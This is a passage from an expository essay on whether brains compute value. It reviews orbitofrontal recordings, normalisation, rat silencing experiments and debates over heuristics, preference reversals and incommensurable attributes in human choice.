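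The two researchers kept the simulated networks whose total activity had a correlation with value of between 0.05 and 0.1, as in their human recordings. On average, 52.2 per cent of the neurons in those networks correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8 per cent in an earlier set of monkey recordings. The similarity shows that a near-even split is compatible with a value system, though the researchers had designed the networks to produce value. If real brains work similarly, averaging a region's activity would discard most of the information about value, and anyone trying to measure it would have to estimate the weights.

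### Two drinks in one offer

In Hayden and Niv's additivity test, a value signal should respond to a new pair of rewards as it would to a single reward of their combined size. A random code for identity should fail this test. Hayden and Niv also require a value signal to stay the same when an experimenter changes an animal's preference without changing the reward, for instance by exposing the animal to one option more often. The evidence so far goes against this second requirement, since OFC activity changes when such methods alter preferences. A defender of the value interpretation could answer that the option has become worth more to the chooser, and no independent measure of worth exists to settle the point.

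The bundle experiments come closest to the test that Hayden and Niv proposed, though none of them amounts to it. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) found that some neurons in monkeys combined the values of both juices in a bundle, while others coded the components separately. *Is the whole the sum of its parts*, which examines how the human brain values bundles, describes earlier research as inconclusive about whether it has a unified value signal for them.

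### Signals that change with the alternatives

Tremblay and Schultz reported in 1999 that some OFC neurons responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv read most later findings as showing a similar dependence on what else is available. This dependence remains when the options are shown one at a time. Responses to the first option correlate with its value but also with how likely the animal is to choose it, and responses to the second often follow the difference in value between the two. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports many OFC neurons that encoded this difference once the second option appeared.

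Hayden and Niv conclude that such neurons represent a relative preference that results from a comparison, which leaves open where the comparison's input came from. They also argue that such a signal could show only whether an option's value is higher than another's, not what that value is.

The best reply is that OFC neurons have to rescale their responses to the values on offer because their firing rate is limited. Suppose the limit is 50 spikes a second. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1,000 drops of juice, each drop would add 0.05 spikes a second, too little to detect against ordinary variation in firing. If the neuron adjusts to a session with offers of up to 10 drops, each drop adds 5 spikes a second.

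Rescaling also explains why the two groups of monkey experiments disagreed. Suppose rewards A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1. Tremblay and Schultz presented each pair in its own block of trials. A neuron that adjusts to the highest value in the block would respond to B at two thirds of its maximum when A was the alternative, and at its maximum when C was. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs within a session, so the highest value was always 3 and the neuron would always respond to B at two thirds of its maximum. On this account, the neurons encode B's value in both experiments, on a scale that depends on recent offers. Hayden and Niv consider a relative preference code the simpler explanation, but it does not predict the stable responses that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found.

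Slow rescaling can't explain a signal that changes within a second, when another option appears on the screen. Divisive normalisation can. In this operation, which is common in sensory areas of the brain, the activity of nearby neurons divides each neuron's response. A standard form for value is

*R*ᵢ = *K* × *V*ᵢ ÷ (σ + sum of the values of all the options)

*R*ᵢ is the response to option *i*, *V*ᵢ is its value, *K* is the maximum response, and σ is a constant that keeps the response finite and sets how quickly it saturates. With *K* = 60 spikes a second, σ = 2, option A worth 6 and option B worth 4, the denominator is 12. Adding a third option worth 3 raises it to 15.

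| Options on offer | Response to A | Response to B | Response to C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 20 | | 10 |
| A, B and C | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The response to A falls by a fifth even though A hasn't changed. An observer could still recover the values. If *T* is the total response to all the options, their total value is σ*T* ÷ (*K* − *T*). With three options *T* is 52, which gives 2 × 52 ÷ 8 = 13, the correct total. Multiplying 13 by A's share of the total response gives A's value, 6. So a response that depends on the alternatives can still contain information about value. Recovering that value would be difficult in practice, because the observer would need to know *K*, σ and the response to every option. Measuring *T* as 53 instead of 52 would raise the inferred total from 13 to about 15.

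*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) cites recordings that fit normalisation in medial OFC and in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. The pattern in medial OFC was much weaker when the monkey had to take a particular option. This suggests normalisation may be part of the comparison itself, which would support Hayden and Niv's reading of the signal as something other than an input.

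Normalisation also implies that a good third option should make people worse at choosing between the other two, even if they never take it. In the example, the third option narrows the gap between the signals for A and B from 10 to 8. If random variation in that gap has a standard deviation of 10, the signal for A will exceed the signal for B on 84 per cent of trials with two options and 79 per cent with three.

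Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) reported this effect in both monkeys and people in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*. Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, did not find it in either a direct replication or an eye-tracking experiment, although valuable third options did attract people's gaze. Webb, Glimcher and Louie reanalysed the new data and concluded that normalisation was present. Chau and colleagues (2014) had reported the opposite effect, with better choices when the third option was worth more. The behavioural evidence currently gives little support to either side. Failing to find the effect would not show that neurons don't normalise, since later stages might correct for the normalisation, as they seem to do for slower rescaling.

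### Sweetness against sweetness

Perkins and Rich's own experiment challenges the view that the brain represents value cleanly, and does so more directly than context dependence does. Most recording studies show each option as a single picture or group of symbols, so a neuron that responds to one feature can look as if it responds to the whole option. Perkins and Rich displayed the features separately. Two male rhesus monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each drink appeared as two bars, the left showing sweetness and the right showing probability, and each bar had five possible heights. A camera tracked where the monkeys looked as they chose.

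Blue and yellow bars were taller for sweeter or more probable drinks, while magenta and green bars were shorter. A monkey can compare two blue bars by seeing which is taller. To compare a blue bar with a magenta one, it has to work out what each height means, so mistakes are more likely. The mistakes therefore give a clue to which bars the monkey relates to each other.

If a monkey first combines each drink's sweetness and probability into one value, it should do worse when the bars for those two attributes follow opposite rules. If it instead compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, it should do worse when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, follow opposite rules. Perkins and Rich tested this on about 21,000 trials in which one drink was better on both attributes, so there was a correct answer. Both monkeys made more errors when like attributes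 had opposite rules, though for one monkey the difference was barely significant. Opposite rules within a drink made no difference. The monkeys also shifted their gaze more often between like attributes than between the two bars of one drink.

Perkins and Rich recorded 322 OFC neurons during these choices. At any given time, about 10 per cent responded to both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen drink in the same direction, as integrated value requires. Almost none did so for the drink the monkey rejected. Between 20 and 30 per cent responded to a single attribute. The statistical thresholds don't explain this difference, since the researchers set them to give each pattern the same false-positive rate.

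Early in a trial, up to a fifth of the neurons encoded whether an attribute was the better or worse of its kind. About half a second later, neurons more commonly encoded whether an attribute belonged to the chosen drink. Signs of integration appeared only late and only for the chosen drink, so Perkins and Rich suggest that the integrated signal reflects the outcome the monkey expects from its decision and does not help produce the decision.

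The clearest evidence of comparison came when the researchers aligned the recordings to the monkeys' eye movements. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at one sweetness bar, activity tended to rise with that bar's value and fall with the value of the other sweetness bar. When the monkey looked at the other bar, the pattern reversed. Probability bars showed the same effect. Across neurons, the weights on the two drinks' sweetness correlated at −0.47, and the weights on their probability at −0.86. The weights on the sweetness and probability of a single drink showed no such relationship. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels for which attribute the monkey was looking at, and simulated neurons that ignored gaze almost never produced it.

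The design limits how far these results extend. Both drinks always had the same two attributes, shown side by side in separate bars, which makes it unusually easy to compare one attribute at a time. An orange and a concert ticket have few attributes in common, and Perkins and Rich accept that such choices may need integrated values. They also consider the evidence for comparing integrated values stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) than in OFC. The order of information also matters, since in an earlier experiment that revealed attributes one at a time, neurons behaved more as integration predicts when both attributes of one option came first. Only two monkeys took part, both with more than two years' experience of the task, and at most a tenth of the neurons passed the threshold for the gaze-dependent signal at any moment. Perkins and Rich also did not alter the neurons'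 activity, so their results can't show that the monkeys' choices depended on it.

Comparing attributes separately does not remove the need for a common scale. The monkeys traded sweetness against probability, and a model that adds the two with weights fitted their choices. The apartments from earlier show what this involves. The canal apartment totals 6.1 and the station apartment 5.7, a difference of 0.4. Someone who never computes either total can weight the differences between the apartments instead:

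0.4 × (7 − 6) + 0.3 × (4 − 6) + 0.3 × (7 − 5) = 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.4

The two methods always agree when the attributes combine by addition. The second method assigns no value to either apartment, so it doesn't meet Hayden and Niv's definition of a common currency. But it must still express differences in rent and size in the same units, which may be enough for Sripada's definition, since that allows a scale for differences. Perkins and Rich's recordings don't establish whether the brain combines the weighted differences or, if it does, where.

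### Rats without orbitofrontal cortex

If OFC computes the values on which choices depend, silencing it should disrupt those choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues tested this in rats in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, using a version of Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's task. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour (such as bacon or banana) and number of food pellets on offer. The rate at which rats traded one flavour for another varied widely between animals, which suggests that they were choosing by their own preferences. On half of the trials, the researchers used light to silence neurons in the middle part of OFC in six rats.

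Silencing OFC did not change the rats' choices. Across 50 sessions, the average exchange rate was about 1.65 pellets to one whether OFC was active or silenced, and the experiment would have detected a change of about a tenth. Their choices were no more erratic, and their exchange rates remained consistent across flavours. If one banana pellet is worth two grain pellets and one grain pellet is worth 1.5 grape pellets, then a banana pellet should be worth three grape pellets, and the rats' rates fit this pattern about as well as they did with OFC active. The same laboratory had earlier silenced lateral OFC, the outer part of the region, and found no effect there either.

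The negative result is only as convincing as the evidence that the silencing worked. One reviewer for the journal eLife objected that testing seemed to begin two or three weeks after the researchers injected the virus that makes neurons light-sensitive, which may be too soon. Both checks on the method came weeks later, when the virus had been active for longer. The journal rejected the paper, and Gardner and colleagues appealed, explaining that two to three weeks was only the recovery time from surgery and that testing began seven or eight weeks after the injection. The editors accepted that the objection rested on a misunderstanding. A further analysis found no effect of silencing early, midway or late in the eight weeks of testing.

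The checks on the silencing support the result. Light reduced firing in slices of the rats' brains. It also made four of the rats give up sooner on a task in which each pellet required more lever presses than the last, though the reviewer considered this effect rather small. The silencing was therefore strong enough to change one behaviour related to value, but it did not change the pellet choices.

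These findings conflict with the experiments in which silencing OFC disrupted choices in mice and in Gore and colleagues' rats. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) suggest that one possible reason is the animals' experience with the choices. In their laboratory's work, silencing lateral OFC impaired rats' choices the first time they met a new pair of pellets, even when they knew both pellets from other pairs. It also disrupted the usual change in choices after the rats had eaten their fill of one flavour. When a pair was familiar and the pellets' value had not changed, the rats chose normally with OFC silenced. They could have relied on learned tendencies or on value signals in other brain areas. Gardner and colleagues favour the explanation that several overlapping circuits can each support a well-practised choice.

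### A map of the task

Zhou and colleagues propose that OFC mainly represents the structure of the task an animal faces. They borrow the concept of a state from reinforcement learning, where a state includes everything that matters to what happens next, even things the animal can't currently see. For example, a lever on the left might always have given food until the experimenter secretly switches the food to the right. An animal that recognises "the levers have switched" as a separate state can change its behaviour at once, while one that doesn't must slowly unlearn its old habit. An animal can use this representation of the task to work out value, among other things.

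Schuck and colleagues showed people a face superimposed on a house and asked them to judge the age of one or the other, depending on what had happened on the previous trial. The task had 16 states, many of which participants could identify only by remembering earlier trials, and OFC activity distinguished them. Zhou and colleagues gave rats two sequences of odours with identical rewards at every step. OFC neurons distinguished the sequences even at points where the odour was also the same, so neither value nor smell could explain the difference.

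The evidence that is hardest to explain with a pure value theory comes from learning without reward. Rats first experience two neutral cues together, such as a tone and a light. They later learn that the light predicts food, and then expect food after the tone as well. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) during the first stage, when neither cue has any value, prevents the rats from later expecting food after the tone.

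The task-map theory has problems too. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes monkeys with extensive OFC damage that performed normally on a task requiring them to keep track of an unseen strategy. Other areas, including the hippocampus, also seem to represent task states, so the theory may not explain what is distinctive about OFC. But lesions are also a problem for the value theory, because monkeys without OFC can still learn which objects bring reward and retain what they learned before the damage. Padoa-Schioppa answers that the values an animal uses in learning are unrelated to those it uses in economic choice, which protects the value theory but narrows it.

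The two theories may describe different parts of one computation. Pessiglione and Daunizeau's network builds value from features that also locate a trial within the task, so an observer could decode the task state even after removing the effect of value. In another reconciliation, which Barack attributes to Knudsen and Wallis, OFC sets or updates the values of states that other areas represent. That would explain why silencing OFC affects choices involving new pairs or recently devalued foods but not familiar choices, though it would not easily explain why rats need OFC to associate a tone with a light.

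### The version that survives

A strong form of the clean-representation view holds that OFC contains a fixed number for each option and that the brain uses these numbers in every choice. The silencing experiments in trained rats and Perkins and Rich's recordings make this view very hard to defend. Context dependence is a much weaker objection, because a brain can rescale a value or divide it by the values of the other options without losing it.

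A more modest version of the value hypothesis fits the evidence better. The brain can compute what options are worth, or how much better one is than another, when a choice is new or an outcome's worth has changed. It spreads the result across neurons with positive and negative weights, scales it to the current options, and probably computes it in more than one area. When options share attributes, it may compare those attributes directly without computing a total for either option. This version still requires a common scale for trading one attribute against another, and the best evidence for such a scale is still the exchange rates in the animals' choices. Anyone trying to read values from the orbitofrontal cortex would do better to record during unfamiliar choices than familiar ones, and would need to know what else was on offer and where the chooser was looking.

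## Do people choose by rules of thumb instead of calculating value?

The monkeys in the juice experiments chose between the same few drinks hundreds of times. People more often choose between options with many features, such as jobs, apartments and investments. Psychologists have found patterns in those choices that a fixed value for each option can't explain, and some conclude that people rarely calculate value.

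*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) sorts theories of choice into three classes. In value-first theories, the chooser values each option independently and takes the one with the highest value. Expected utility theory is value-first, and it calculates an option's value by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Prospect theory is also value-first, but it measures gains and losses from a reference point and weights probabilities unevenly. Under any value-first theory, someone who prefers a banana to a sandwich should still prefer the banana to the sandwich when an apple is also available.

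In some theories, people have an internal scale of value but judge each option partly by comparing it with the others. In regret theory, an outcome is worth less if another option would have turned out better. In decision field theory, the chooser's attention shifts between attributes, and differences in value add up until one option is far enough ahead.

Comparison-only theories hold that people choose by comparing options, without placing each one on an internal scale of value. Vlaev and colleagues liken this to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier object without showing what either one weighs. A person who chose this way could still have stable preferences if they usually compared things against the same background.

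### A rule with three steps

The priority heuristic is a well-known rule for choosing without calculating an overall value. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed it for difficult choices between gambles. When two gambles each have two possible outcomes and neither can lose money, the steps are:

1. Compare the smallest amounts the gambles can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest amount on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
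2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum.

The rule rounds the tenth to the nearest number in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on. The order of its steps comes partly from an experiment with 41 students, who chose between pairs of gambles with a minimum of zero. For example, 88 per cent preferred a 50 per cent chance of €500 to a 10 per cent chance of €2,500. Since most students favoured the better odds over the bigger prize, Brandstätter and colleagues put probability before the maximum.

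In the first of a classic pair of problems, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The minimum outcomes are 3,000 and zero, a difference of 3,000. The rule compares this difference with a tenth of 4,000, which is 400 and rounds to 500. Because the difference is larger, the rule picks the certain 3,000, as 80 per cent of people did.

The second problem divides both chances of winning by four, so people choose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Both minimums are now zero. The chances of getting nothing are 75 and 80 per cent, only five points apart, so under the rule the choice depends on the maximum, which favours the gamble for 4,000. Sixty-five per cent of people chose it.

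Expected utility theory can't allow both choices. Let *u* be the worth of an amount of money, with *u*(0) = 0. Then:

certain 3,000 preferred: *u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000), so *u*(3,000) ÷ *u*(4,000) > 0.8

chance of 4,000 preferred: 0.2 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000), so *u*(3,000) ÷ *u*(4,000) < 0.8

No function of any shape satisfies both lines. Careless mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, because random errors would normally shrink a majority without reversing it.

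However, a theory can assign values to options without using expected utility. Suppose that worth is proportional to money, but that people treat chances of 80, 25 and 20 per cent as if they were 60, 29 and 26 per cent. These figures are invented, but prospect theory includes distortions of this kind. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,400, less than the certain 3,000. In the second problem, the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040, more than the 25 per cent chance of 3,000, which is worth 870. The switch is therefore evidence against expected utility, but either the priority heuristic or another formula for value can explain it.

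Circular preferences would distinguish the two explanations better. Suppose someone following the rule can choose between a 30 per cent chance of $5.00, a 36 per cent chance of $4.75 and a 42 per cent chance of $4.50. The chances of winning differ by only six points between neighbouring gambles, so they choose $5.00 over $4.75 and $4.75 over $4.50. But the chances of winning $5.00 and $4.50 differ by 12 points, so they choose $4.50 over $5.00. Someone who gave each gamble a fixed value would make all three choices only by mistake. Brandstätter and colleagues found that their rule reproduced such a circle in existing data. Birnbaum (2010) looked for circles predicted by a similar rule that compares one attribute at a time, and the data did not confirm them.

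### Where the rule predicts badly

Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, gave 167 students gambles designed to avoid the exceptions that defenders of the rule had claimed. In one set of problems, the riskier gamble paid $100 or $5 and the safer one paid $50 or $20. The chance of the larger prize was the same for both gambles but varied between problems. The minimums always differ by $15, which is more than a tenth of $100, so the priority heuristic picks the safer gamble every time. The students did not:

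| Chance of the larger prize | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share preferring the safer gamble | 24% | 41% | 66% | 83% | 87% |

These preferences make sense if people weigh the prizes by their probabilities. At 90 per cent, the riskier gamble pays $90.50 on average and the safer one pays $47. At 10 per cent, the averages are $14.50 and $23. Someone who stopped after comparing the minimum prizes would not consider the change in probability, and so would choose the same gamble both times.

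Birnbaum's main test is also a problem for several theories of value. One of its four pairs of problems was:

| | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 60% $92, 10% $90, 30% $7 | 80% $66, 10% $8, 10% $7 |
| Second problem | 70% $92, 20% $8, 10% $7 | 70% $66, 10% $63, 20% $7 |

The riskier gamble is better in the second problem than in the first, and the safer one is worse, so anyone who takes the riskier gamble in the first problem should also take it in the second. Birnbaum estimated that 62 per cent of the students preferred the riskier gamble in the first problem but the safer one in the second. Expected utility theory and the later version of prospect theory rule out this switch. The priority heuristic predicts the opposite switch, and it correctly predicted only one of the eight majority choices in this test.

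The model that did best still computes a value for each gamble, but it gives an outcome more total weight when the description splits it in two. In the first problem, the riskier gamble has two large prizes, $92 and $90, and the model gives them more weight than a single prize with the same total probability. If this model is right, people do calculate a value for a gamble, but the value depends partly on how the gamble is described.

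Other studies examined the steps people take when they choose. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the three quantities in the rule independently and found no support for it. Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that the rule does not account for how often people switch between an outcome and its probability. We would expect such switching if people combine the two, but it doesn't prove that they multiply them.

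Brandstätter and colleagues replied to such results by arguing that people have a toolbox of heuristics and use something other than the priority heuristic for some problems. This is plausible, but Birnbaum objects that no experiment could refute it if its defenders can add a new heuristic after every failure. The priority heuristic looks like a poor general account of risky choice. People may still use several rules, but to test this, researchers would have to specify in advance when people use each one.

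### Prices that depend on the question

A stronger argument against stored values comes from asking about the same options in different ways. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between pairs of bets and later name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 for the safer bet and $3.94 for the long shot.

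In one experiment, many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet was much rarer, so random noise around a fixed value does not explain the results well. The usual explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

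Hayden and Niv cite such mismatches as evidence against a single internal value, and credit Lichtenstein and Slovic with the idea that preferences are constructed. On this view, a person has no ranking of the two bets until a question directs attention to some of the bets' features.

Vlaev and colleagues describe query theory, a possible explanation of how people construct values. People ask themselves a series of questions about an object, and answering the early questions makes it harder to recall answers to later ones. Sellers and buyers ask the questions in different orders, so a seller might think first about reasons to keep a mug, and a buyer about what else the money could buy. They would then recall different reasons and name different prices, even if they knew the same facts about the mug.

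The answers people can choose from can also affect how they value a gamble. In one experiment that Vlaev and colleagues review, people judged what a 50 per cent chance of winning £200 was worth. The most popular answer was £60 when the options were £40, £50, £60 and £70, but £100 when they were £90, £100, £110 and £120. Someone who thought the gamble was worth £80 should have picked £70 from the first list and £90 from the second. Picking £60 over £70 suggests a value below about £65, while picking £100 over £90 suggests one above about £95.

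People also have trouble putting a stable price on an experience they have just had. In another experiment, participants received one electric shock and then decided how much of their money for that trial they would pay to avoid fifteen more. They offered more to avoid a given shock when recent shocks had been milder, and their offers depended strongly on the cash they had for that trial rather than on their overall wealth. A theory that the brain values pain and money in a common currency would have to explain why the exchange rate depended on both recent shocks and cash in hand.

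In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, treated them as a price in dollars, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing their answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

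The students' valuations were still orderly relative to one another. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They found it again when they asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Participants who first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents. But both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

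Some later attempts to repeat the anchoring results found much weaker effects, so the threefold difference for the keyboard is probably not typical. Preference reversals are better established. Anchoring mostly raises or lowers the prices people state and may leave the order of the products intact, but in a preference reversal the two elicitation methods produce different rankings.

### Ranks in place of amounts

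Decision by sampling is a theory of how people could judge amounts without any internal scale. Vlaev and colleagues describe a chooser who repeatedly compares an attribute of an option, such as its price, with other prices that are present or come to mind, and notes only whether it is better or worse. Each option has a counter for favourable comparisons, and the chooser takes the first option whose counter reaches a threshold.

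The share of comparisons in which an amount is the larger one acts as its subjective value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of a worker who thinks of two lower incomes and six higher ones. The worker's own income is higher than two of the eight, so its relative rank is 0.25. A pay rise would feel like an improvement only if it took the worker's income above another of the incomes that came to mind.

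This process can produce curves that economists usually attribute to utility. Suppose someone remembers ten sums of money: £3, £5, £8, £12, £20, £35, £60, £120, £300 and £900. Small sums outnumber large ones, as they do in everyday life.

| Amount | £10 | £50 | £100 | £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of remembered sums it exceeds | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The first £50 raises the rank by 0.6, the next £50 by 0.1, and the next £400 by only 0.2. These diminishing returns resemble Bernoulli's logarithm, although the person has only a handful of amounts in memory. Vlaev and colleagues report that the same approach can explain why people weigh losses more heavily than gains and why they overestimate small probabilities.

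If people judge value by whichever amounts come to mind, a survey could get consistent answers without measuring a lasting preference. A different set of examples would change the answers. People who see similar prices from day to day would keep giving similar answers, so a researcher who only repeated the survey might mistake the reliable results for evidence of a stored value.

### Seven attributes and three apartments

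Walasek and Brown argue that people compare options by rank because their values lack a common scale. They call two values incommensurable if there is no higher-level value, such as utility or happiness, on which to compare them. In their example, two candidates for a university post differ in teaching rating and h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite someone's work. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. In their view, no fact determines whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's three-point lead in teaching.

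Walasek and Brown do allow trade-offs within a single value. Suppose that a standard deviation of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 of a standard deviation, and a standard deviation of conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who is one standard deviation more extraverted and one less conscientious than another should then be better at teaching by 0.3 of a standard deviation. They call a value like teaching a covering value, because it is what the candidates are being compared on. When several covering values matter at once, people must either pick one or count how many each option wins on.

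Counting wins leads to trouble familiar from elections. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the voters' own rankings are
- its ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two
- it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does
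- no single voter always decides the result.

Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to one person by treating the attributes as voters. In their example, each of three attributes puts three apartments in a different order:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

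Someone who compares apartments two at a time and picks the one that is better on more attributes can have circular preferences. They might choose Apartment 1 over Apartment 2 for its location and size, Apartment 2 over Apartment 3 for its location and rent, and Apartment 3 over Apartment 1 for its rent and size.

Adding up ranks (1 for best, 3 for worst) avoids the circle but creates a different inconsistency. Walasek and Brown extend the example to seven attributes by using the location row three times and the other two rows twice each, under new names such as parking and lighting. The ranks add up to 13, 14 and 15 for Apartments 1, 2 and 3, so Apartment 1 is best and Apartment 3 is worst. If Apartment 2 becomes unavailable, the other two are ranked again, and the totals become 11 for Apartment 1 and 10 for Apartment 3. The person now prefers Apartment 3, although neither apartment has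 changed.

The theorem means that any method of combining ranks will fail for some sets of options, not that every such choice is inconsistent. A person who always chose by location would avoid the problem, because that is like letting one voter decide every election. Someone who knew how much better each apartment was on each attribute, and could compare those amounts across attributes, would avoid it too. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if values lacked a common scale, but it can't show that they do. People's actual inconsistencies are compatible with the lack of a common scale without proving it.

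Walasek and Brown accept that it is hard to prove that people have no common scale. They support their view partly with a thought experiment. If an experimenter told people that battery life mattered most in a phone, Walasek and Brown would expect the usual effects of adding a third option to disappear. But those effects would also disappear if people had a common scale and had been told to put all the weight on battery life.

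The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would readily accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown answer that she might be using a rule that involves no trade-off, such as treating the infection first. But if the added risk were one in two, many women would hesitate, and probably more so if the infection were mild. A rule based on both the size of the risk and the severity of the infection would be hard to tell apart from a trade-off.

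Counting wins also makes a trade-off, because it treats a win on parking as exactly as important as a win on rent. Someone who wanted rent to count for more would need some way to compare the two. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that rules that examine attributes in order of importance have the same difficulty. They conclude that the order must come from something other than a common value, but they do not say what.

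### Rules that look like values

We may not be able to tell from someone's choices alone whether they followed a rule or calculated a value, as with the three apartment hunters. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) examines a rule for choosing between two options with two attributes. The chooser finds the attribute on which the options differ more and takes the option that is better on it.

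The rule always picks the same option as a value model because the difference that is larger in absolute size determines the sign of the two differences' sum. Let *d*₁ be the first option's advantage on one attribute and *d*₂ its advantage on the other, in units that already reflect how much each attribute matters. A chooser who adds up values takes the first option when *d*₁ + *d*₂ is positive. If the two advantages are +3 and −2, the sum is +1, so this chooser takes the first option. A chooser who follows the rule looks only at the larger difference, +3, and also takes the first option.

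With three attributes, adding up the differences and following the largest one can lead to different choices. Advantages of +4, +4 and −6 add up to +2, but the largest difference is −6, so the rule picks the other option. Experiments with more than two attributes can therefore distinguish the two methods, but much of the research on risk, delay and social choice uses problems with only two. To use Piantadosi and Hayden's rule, a person also has to determine which attribute varies more. They could do this without any notion of worth by comparing each difference with the usual spread of that attribute, but only if the options have attributes in common.

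People's own descriptions suggest that rules of thumb sometimes lead to the same choices as calculating expected value. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013), which compares models of how people reach a choice, cites a study in which participants talked through their decisions. When their choices matched the expected value, they had rarely calculated it. More often they made simple remarks, such as that $900 is a lot more than $125, or that an event with a 30 per cent chance just won't happen.

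Much larger data sets help to compare models, though they can't remove this ambiguity. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices between about 13,000 pairs of gambles, made by more than 14,000 people, and used them to train neural networks under different theoretical constraints. Networks that had to value each gamble separately predicted choices less well than networks that could take the other gamble into account. A simpler model, which had two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities and learned which to apply to each problem, came close to the best. These results count against a single fixed formula, but the successful models still calculated values.

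In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues reported that a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments predicted new participants' behaviour better than established psychological models in nearly all the experiments. Its accuracy is a useful benchmark for how predictable people are. But a model that flexible could imitate the adder, the comparer or the repeater from the apartment example, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

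### Using value to pick a rule

Sripada accepts that people often use heuristics and that they don't then choose between the options directly by value, but argues that value guides the earlier choice of which heuristic to use. People do seem to adapt their method to the decision. They tend to look at only one or two attributes when those are enough to identify the best option, and they use something closer to adding up all the attributes when many matter.

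Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed a model of how people might learn to do this. It estimates what each strategy is worth for a given kind of problem:

value of a strategy = expected benefit of the choice it leads to − cost of the time and effort it takes

After using a strategy, the person sees how well it worked and revises the estimate. Suppose that adding up every score takes five hours and finds the better apartment 95 per cent of the time, while comparing a few attributes takes one hour and finds it 90 per cent of the time. If choosing the wrong apartment typically costs the tenant the equivalent of $1,000, the extra accuracy is worth 0.05 × $1,000, or $50. The four extra hours are worthwhile only if the tenant values an hour at less than $12.50.

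Sripada reports that Lieder and Griffiths tested four predictions of their model in different learning situations, and that the results favoured it over three simpler accounts of how people select strategies. Sripada considers the overall evidence on this point encouraging but not decisive. But Hayden and Niv note that people can spend a long time choosing between brands of tuna, although their time is worth far more than the money they might save. People who valued strategies accurately would stop sooner, unless they were slow to learn or enjoyed the comparison.

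Even if Sripada is right, knowing the value of a strategy tells us little about the value of an option. The calculation above uses the value of an hour and the typical loss from a mistake, but not what the canal apartment is worth to this tenant. A researcher who measured the strategy's value perfectly would learn when the tenant thinks carefully, but not which apartment the tenant prefers.

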